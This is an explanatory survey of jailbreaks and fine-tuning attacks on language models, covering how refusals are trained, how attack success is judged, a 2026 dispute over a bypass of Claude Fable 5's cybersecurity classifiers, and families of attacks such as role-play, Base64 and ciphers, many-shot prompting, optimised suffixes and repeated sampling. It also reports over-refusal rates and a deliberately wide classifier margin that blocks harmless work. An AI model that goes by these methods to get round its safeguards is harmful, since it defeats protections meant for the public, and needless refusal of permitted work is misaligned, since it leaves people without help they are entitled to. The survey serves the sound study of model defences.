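# Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks on language models' learned behaviour, and training-level defences

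## How models learn to refuse, and what stands around them

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Two kinds of attack defeat that training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway, without changing the model. A fine-tuning attack changes the model through further training that weakens or replaces its refusals. Why either attack works depends on how the model learned to refuse and on what other safeguards the provider puts around it.

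### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It handles text as tokens, which are chunks ranging from a single character to a whole word. Given a string of tokens, the function produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the string and runs the function again. Because of that randomness, a model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

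Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction (p = 0.9) costs about 0.1, and a bad miss (p = 0.01) costs about 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A gradient step moves every weight w a little way downhill:

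w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Developers and attackers use the same update rule with different text and a different loss. The rule does not identify or protect the weights involved in safety.

### Where refusal enters

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict text from the web, books and other sources. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has no particular habit of refusing requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared open models at successive stages of training and found that the base versions almost never refused, while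 the versions trained to follow instructions refused reliably.

Models mostly learn to refuse in the second stage, supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of prompts and good replies and train the model on them with the same next-token loss. When a prompt asks for something prohibited, the good reply is a refusal, so each training step on such a pair makes the opening words of a refusal a little more probable after similar requests.

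A third stage trains the model on comparisons or scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to a prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to produce replies that score well (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes teaching refusal with pairs in which the chosen reply was a refusal and, in one of the two schemes compared, the rejected reply was the model's own earlier answer. Many developers also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem,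 but this method has little to do with refusals directly.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured the effect of each training stage on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, translated into dozens of languages. Before extra safety training, the model complied with 15.9% of them. Training on supervised examples cut that to 1.7% but raised refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) from 4.5% to 14.1%. Preference training then lowered over-refusal to 5.3%, with compliance with harmful requests at 2.0%, so here it mostly repaired the side effects of the supervised stage. In the parallel run on another model, Apertus, about nine in ten of the preference pairs concerned harmless requests, because after the supervised stage the model rarely complied with harmful ones, leaving little to compare.

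Refusals learned this way can weaken under unrelated training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that preference training on a general-purpose dataset lowered refusal rates in small models. The rate fell less when the final stretch of pre-training had included safety-related text, ending at 69.1%, compared with 59.0% when that stretch had been ordinary web text.

The knowledge behind a harmful answer usually survives supervised and preference training. Both reward a different reply, and a model can reach a low loss by changing when it uses the knowledge. Training also could not easily erase the knowledge as a by-product, since much of the same chemistry or programming is used to answer harmless questions. One sign that it survives is that Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral that its makers had trained to stop refusing, often gave detailed harmful answers to prohibited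 requests in tests by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*).

Weaker evidence comes from repeating the same requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without using a jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries at each, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. They suggest that alignment training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but leave this as a hypothesis because some of the extra "successes" were incoherent. Keeping harmful material out of the pre-training data is a surer safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the filtering of training data the safeguard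 that is currently hardest to remove after release.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Businesses do it to teach a model their house style or trade vocabulary. It costs very little compared with the original training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while Souly and colleagues needed only six hours on one graphics card to fine-tune a two-billion-parameter model to grade answers.

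For larger models, updating every weight still takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues presented in 2022, gets around this. Much of a model consists of big tables of weights (matrices). LoRA freezes each such matrix W and learns a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices B and A whose product has the same shape:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r is small. Training adjusts only r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The correction fits in a small file, which its owner can merge into the model or remove.

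A small correction to a model's weights, such as the one LoRA adds, can change its behaviour a great deal. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to turn a general seven-billion-parameter model into a specialist grader of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on their test rose from about 82% to 95%. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can use the same method with equally few resources.

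### Three levels of access

An attacker with chat access, through a website or a programming interface, controls the prompts, the number of attempts, and sometimes a few settings such as how random the output is. The attacker can't read or change the weights. The provider sees every exchange and can later add a filter or close the account.

A fine-tuning service also lets a customer supply training examples. The provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. An attacker with this access can change the model's learned behaviour, but only through data that the provider can inspect. The provider can also test the altered model before serving it and keep its usual filters in place.

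An attacker who has a model's weights can train it on anything, alter its internal activations while it runs, and make unlimited attempts with nobody watching. Any filter the developer recommended is a separate program that the attacker can leave out. A provider can withdraw a chat product after discovering a problem, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

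### External safeguards

A hosted product contains more than a model. Bengio and colleagues, for example, distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. The safeguards in such a system differ mainly in how much of its activity each one receives as input.

| External safeguard | Data it receives | When it acts |
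|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message, sometimes with earlier turns | Before the model replies |
| Output classifier | The model's reply, often with the request | During or just after the reply |
| Tool-call monitor | An action the model requests (code to run, a message to send) and its details, sometimes with the surrounding task | Before the action runs, or soon after |
| Session monitor | A whole conversation or task, including the results of actions | At intervals or at the end |
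| Account review | Records from many sessions of one customer, with account details | Hours to weeks later |

A classifier here is usually a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Safeguards further down the table cover more context and act later. Any safeguard will miss misuse that looks innocent in the data it receives.

Account-level enforcement also makes proprietary models harder to study. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of the programs that score jailbreaks, left out proprietary models partly because providers kept suspending accounts for submitting harmful text. Much of the published evidence on attacks therefore concerns open-weight models running without the safeguards in the table.

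### Measuring attack success

Attack success rate is the share of prohibited test requests that a judge counts as fulfilled. Nguyen and colleagues write the usual version as

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[some attempt t ≤ Kᵢ has J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1]

There are n requests, and Kᵢ is the number of attempts at request qᵢ. The model's reply on attempt t is yᵢₜ, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracketed term is 1 if any attempt at the request succeeded.

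An attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, even if the attack doesn't improve. Real attempts are not independent, but making more of them still helps in practice. When Neuwinger and colleagues put requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct inside existing jailbreak wrappers, one wrapper succeeded on 20% of the requests, and at least one of ten succeeded on 60%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, the figures were 1% and 4%.

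The judge is the other weak point. Early studies often searched the reply for stock phrases of refusal and counted a success if they found none. Souly and colleagues checked this in 2024 against 1,361 answers that people had rated for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on average. Their own method, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the reply refuses and rate how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

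score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

That overstated success by only 0.012. One reason for the gap, they found, was that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to make answers worse, even on harmless exam questions, so a model could comply and still give a useless answer.

The 2026 studies support this. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into languages that are scarce in training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, phrase matching counted 96.0% as successes, while a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. The experiment covered three small models, and nobody had validated the judge against human labels, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either. Automated judges can also undercount successes. For an attack built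 on nested fiction, a trained classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found 37.3%.

Human labels are a more reliable way to check judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One set, built by Huang and colleagues, has 330 answers, none of which contains an explicit refusal. People labelled 73 of them as real successes. A judge that looks only for refusals would report a success rate of 100% on this set, compared with 22% according to the human labels.

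JADES, the best of the six judges, splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one. It agreed with people on 95.2% of the 330 answers and wrongly labelled 3.9% of the failures as successes. On the other set of 400 answers, which included refusals, those figures were 92.3% and 5.8%. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330, but over a third of the answers it labelled as successes were failures.

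A rubric's accuracy also depends on the model that applies it. Mu measured 93.0% accuracy for StrongREJECT on the 330 answers, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Huang and colleagues tested it on the same set with the older GPT-4o-mini and found that it was 80.89% accurate and missed about three quarters of the attacks that had really succeeded.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human labels, found judges much less reliable. It attacked four open models, kept only the answers that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and had people check them. People agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These results are compatible with the accuracies of around 90% in Mu's comparison, because the selection removed the easy cases. They matter for attacks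 that make thousands of attempts per request, since the judge can err on each attempt and one error is enough to count the attack as a success. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the most attempts from first place to last.

Judges also disagree with one another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges and gives its results under several of them. Neuwinger and colleagues rescored 5,000 replies with judges from a different model family. Agreement was high on whether a reply to a harmless request was a refusal (0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was lower on whether an attack had succeeded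 (0.40 to 0.46), mostly because their main judge also counted partial and dual-use answers as successes. Comparisons within the study depended less on the choice of judge than the absolute success rates did. Their safety training cut attack success by 8.4 to 13.7 percentage points under the main judge and by 6.5 to 17.0 under the others.

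## What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that, without changing a model's weights, gets it to do something its developer tried to prevent through training or safeguards. The model has to actually do it, so a reply that agrees to help but offers nothing useful doesn't count.

The developer's intention is the part of the definition that is hard to apply. Academic tests mostly avoid this problem by fixing a list of prohibited requests beforehand and having judge models decide whether a reply fulfils one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The developer of a product in daily use has policies instead of such a list. Some of these policies are vague, and the product's safeguards often block more than the policies forbid.

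### Neighbouring terms

A classifier is a separate program from the model, so a user who gets a message past it may still be refused by the model. An output classifier can also block a reply after the model has complied. If a product has both layers, a harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail, but people call the failure of either one a jailbreak.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The victim is usually the user. The instructions may call for an action, such as forwarding a document, that the model would rightly perform if its user asked, so training it to refuse harmful requests helps little. Hidden instructions can also contain a jailbreak, and some lists merge the two categories. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* classifies jailbreaking as a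 form of prompt injection, which ranks first in the list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit.

A fine-tuning attack changes the weights. Once it has worked, the attacker can ask plainly and needs no special input.

Separating a jailbreak from a reasonable answer to a borderline request is harder. Much security knowledge is equally useful to attackers and defenders, and a reply that the developer would have accepted isn't a jailbreak, even if it looks alarming out of context. A series of such replies can still together produce something harmful. A firm called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026, to reproduce exploits (working attack programs) for known software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic judged one to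 be a permitted repair. The other ten consisted of requests that its policy allows individually, but the testers hid their overall aim from the model. Four of the ten ended in an exploit, but only after a weaker second model had supplied the critical steps. None of these is a jailbreak under a definition limited to one input and one reply, but that doesn't address concerns about the finished exploits.

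### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government faced the problem of distinguishing a jailbreak from a borderline answer. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that requests that trigger a classifier go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

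Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created the first bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that this could matter to an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

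Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on June 11. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

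Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one official who did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. This suggests that officials worried less about what Amazon's researchers had extracted than about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports fears that a Chinese-linked organisation had gained access to Mythos, and in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) officials complain that Anthropic had dismissed the Amazon report.

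In the talks that followed, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix is known. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had similarly argued on June 12 that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

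Anthropic acknowledged a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in its statement, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which followed on June 30, described a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic argued that the result gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models on the same flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

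Moussouris went further and denied that there had been any bypass. She argued that the requests were defensive, that the model had answered them as it should, and that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value such models than of whether a jailbreak took place.

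The disagreement was mostly about the definition of a jailbreak, since nobody seriously disputed what the model had produced. If a jailbreak is anything that gets an answer the safeguards would otherwise have blocked, Amazon's researchers had one, because Fable 5 had refused the direct request. If the answer must also be the kind the safeguards exist to prevent, the repairs don't qualify and Moussouris is right about them. The code that exploited a flaw is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it wants its classifiers to block, but Moussouris described the researchers' scripts as tests of the repairs. The same code may be both, since checking that a flaw is gone often requires trying to trigger it.

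Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is relevant to how much harm the bypass could do, but it can't establish whether a bypass happened. It also covers only the flaws in the Amazon paper, which were already known or planted. It doesn't show whether the same kind of request would have drawn out flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, which is probably what officials had most reason to ask. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no such capability.

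The models returned without a bypass-proof safeguard. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, at least for this technique, but right about the effect on defenders, because the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

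### The safety margin

Some of the confusion over Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's deliberate choice to have its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, especially on requests close to the boundary between what they allow and what they block. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary well inside the range of harmless requests, so that a harmful request that looks milder than it is should still be blocked. The company calls the band of probably harmless requests blocked for this reason the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

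In July Anthropic published the categories it uses for this in cybersecurity. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system, even when a professional does it as part of an authorised test. They should let through benign uses such as debugging. Low-risk dual use lies in between and includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic is not very concerned about this category but still blocks a large fraction of it. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained falls into this category.

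If getting any blocked answer counts as a jailbreak, blocking more harmless requests makes more jailbreaks possible, and a model with no safeguards cannot be jailbroken at all. The number of reported jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

What counts as a jailbreak also changes with the developer's policy. By September Anthropic had decided to let all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, because it considers searching those more typical of attackers. The review that Fable 5 had refused to do for Amazon's researchers would now be within policy, so a trick for obtaining it would no longer be a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that also make the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

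### Degrees of severity

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous area beyond it, but none of the core harmful material. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor.

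Even one company can vary in how much it says a technique must unlock to be universal. In 2025 Anthropic was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a domain. Its June 2026 statement refers more loosely to a wide range of cyber capabilities. By the end of that month, testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 after thousands of hours of work, according to Anthropic. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that Anthropic said the British government's AI institute had made early progress toward one.

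Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks along with its categories, and is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. The right-hand column below applies the criteria to the Amazon technique as an illustration.

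| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero: it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models | Middling: a simple request, then several manual steps |
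| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to come across | High: an ordinary request, and public since mid-June |

The technique scores zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring and makes it CJS-0. That result depends almost entirely on two judgements in the first row. The first is that the technique should be compared with models that anybody could use in June 2026. The second is that it should get credit only for what the researchers obtained with it, not for what a more ambitious attacker might obtain. If an assessor gave it a 1 because the same request might also expose flaws other models miss, the scores for the other three criteria would count and the total would rise sharply. Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one, for instance if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, but they may not lower it.

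Severity is measured against the tools that exist at the time, so the same output can become less severe as tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

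In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that offers attackers a large gain. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist months to find might rate lower on the scale, so the claim is weaker than saying that no universal jailbreak exists.

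Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid start but objects that they leave out where the model is used. The same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can act on a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The post also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests that an industry body own the scale instead, such as OWASP, which already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard of severity.

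### Pliny's claims and the standing of trained refusals

Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used prompting methods involving several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Obtaining the system prompt is not a jailbreak, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop its models from revealing them.

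Anthropic also denied that the rest was a jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. It also argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, a weakness of nearly all language models. The strongest protections against the most dangerous uses are classifiers that run separately from the model. Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed them to produce truly dangerous content.

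If Anthropic is right about what the answers contained, Pliny's result was at most minor. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on the company's own records of which model replied. The argument about conversational refusals is a less convincing reason to say that no jailbreak occurred. *Redeploying Fable 5* lists training the model to decline dangerous requests among the product's defences. Someone who gets an answer from the model that this training was meant to prevent has defeated one of those defences, even if another remains. It would be clearer to say that Pliny may have jailbroken the model without defeating the classifiers around it.

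Anthropic's reply suggests that the company relies little on trained refusals where the stakes are highest. It expects determined users to get past them and counts on classifiers and later analysis of stored conversations to catch what follows. This design is reasonable for cybersecurity and biology, where Fable 5 has dedicated classifiers. Help Net Security's list of classifier subjects at launch did not include psychological manipulation, one of Pliny's topics, so the trained refusal may have been the main obstacle to an immediate answer there. Users of an open-weight model can leave out every external safeguard, so any remaining protection has to come from the model itself.

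## Why trained refusals fail on unusual prompts

Safety training covers only a small fraction of the ways people can word a request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of failure that later work still builds on. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusing conflict with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand an unusual input but its safety training did not extend to inputs of that kind.

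### Competing objectives

Training pushes a chat model to produce likely text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims don't conflict on most prompts, but a jailbreak can make them conflict by adding an instruction, harmless in itself, that the model would break by refusing. Training has strongly rewarded following such instructions, and once a reply has started cooperatively, an abrupt refusal is an unlikely continuation.

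Wei and colleagues tested this by pairing attacks with controls. They took 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when they were asked plainly. It answered 22% when an attack told it to begin its reply with a cooperative phrase, compared with 6% when a control specified a neutral opening. Another attack forbade the usual wording of refusals and succeeded on 25% of the requests, while a control that reversed its instructions succeeded on none. The content of the added instructions therefore mattered, as the explanation predicts. However, the sample was small (22% of 32 is seven requests), and any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor.

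The conflict is partly built into the training objective. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model π to maximise, on average,

r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π₀ is the model before this stage, and λ sets the penalty for drifting from it. The penalty helps keep the model fluent. It also means that an ideally trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). A very low reward makes a harmful reply very unlikely, but no finite reward makes it impossible. Wei and colleagues cite this penalty in arguing that bigger models and more data won't remove the conflict, and suggest that developers may have to bring human values into pre-training.

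### Mismatched generalisation

Their clearest test of the other cause used Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Large models learn it in pre-training, but safety training is unlikely to include requests written in it. An attack using Base64 succeeded on 34% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. The attack succeeded on 3% of requests with that model, and 91% of the replies were unclear.

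Claude v1.3 also shows how narrow a fix can be. Anthropic seems to have trained it against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed on it. It even refused a harmless request in the same form. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4. On 317 new requests, trying only the three strongest attacks succeeded for 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Two of those three combined several simple attacks and exploited both causes.

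Wei and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with larger models, which would understand more disguises. The prediction about understanding has held up. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put questions from five biology and science tests inside 28 jailbreaks, most of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The experiment measured the models' accuracy on disguised questions and did not test whether they would refuse harmful ones.

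Recent evidence on refusals is better for defenders, at least where the disguise is well known. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports nearly 47,000 attempts each against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using fixed encodings, role-play templates and similar tricks, with success rates of 0.17% and 0.04% respectively. Most of these tricks have been public for years, so developers have had time to train against them. The experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a new one.

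Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, looked for such a gap in combinations of familiar framings. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one framing alone succeeded in one of seven categories of request (14.3%), and a combination of three succeeded in five (71.4%). They conclude that safety training had covered the framings individually but not together. The evidence is thin, because there were only seven categories, the results include only one of the three framings by itself, and a pair of framings did as well as all three. The researchers also suggest that the combination overloads the model's reasoning, and their test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

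Nobody has established the two causes by examining a commercial model's internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and tries to make it more precise by asking which kinds of language each stage of training covered. The two causes are most useful for sorting attacks, though many attacks fit both.

### Families of jailbreak

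Role-play mostly exploits competing objectives, since staying in character is a form of following instructions. In 2023 the most successful of the role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues took from a jailbreak-sharing website worked on 75% of their 32 requests with GPT-4. Fixed templates of this sort now almost always fail on the strongest models. Persuasion, which gives a request a plausible professional or fictional reason, has lasted better. So have adaptive searches, in which a second model rewrites the request in response to the target's replies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares them on 7,826 harmful requests, using only chat access:

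| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fable 5 looks much more resistant to adaptive search than Opus 4.8 only if one includes the attempts that got an empty reply, which were 44% of all attempts on Fable 5 in these two families. The study treats empty replies as the model declining to engage, but some may come from external safeguards. The variation by subject is consistent with this. Attack success rates for both Fable models were close to zero on cybersecurity, which has dedicated classifiers, while 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1 concerning psychological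 manipulation succeeded. The size of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also uncertain, because the later tests used a newer attacking model.

Ciphers and rare languages illustrate mismatched generalisation. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cipher attack had success rates between 39% and 94% across seven small open models from 2023 and 2024, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Rare languages are a weaker example. In Nguyen and colleagues' translation tests, the stricter judge counted only 2.7% as successes. The attack needs a language that the safety training missed but that the model still handles competently, and small models may have few such languages.

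Long contexts full of examples exploit in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains many exchanges in which an assistant complies, continuing the pattern competes with refusing. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the effect follows a power law:

−log p ≈ C · n^(−k)

where p is the probability of the harmful reply, n is the number of examples, and C and k are positive constants. Each doubling of n shrinks the left side by the same factor. Length may also matter by itself, which would be closer to mismatched generalisation. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that long, entirely harmless text around a request raised attack success too, by an amount that depended on where the request stood.

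An optimised suffix is a string, often meaningless to a reader, that a computer search finds using a model's weights. It exploits both causes of failure, because safety training contains nothing like it and the search favours strings that make compliance likely. In Mia and colleagues' tests, the standard version succeeded less than 1% of the time on six of the seven small models and 42.7% of the time on the other. A search for readable text succeeded more than 98% of the time on all seven, so an optimised attack doesn't need to use strange text. Newer models also resist published suffixes better, according to Shida and colleagues.

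Repeated sampling fits neither cause very well, since it can work without changing the request. It exploits the small probability of compliance that remains after training. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the requests eventually got a harmful answer from Llama 2-7B, but a check for refusal phrases would have put the figure at 100%. Attackers usually also vary the surface of the text. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced this version of the attack, found no significant relation between the variations that worked and the topic of the request, so chance seems to play a large part.

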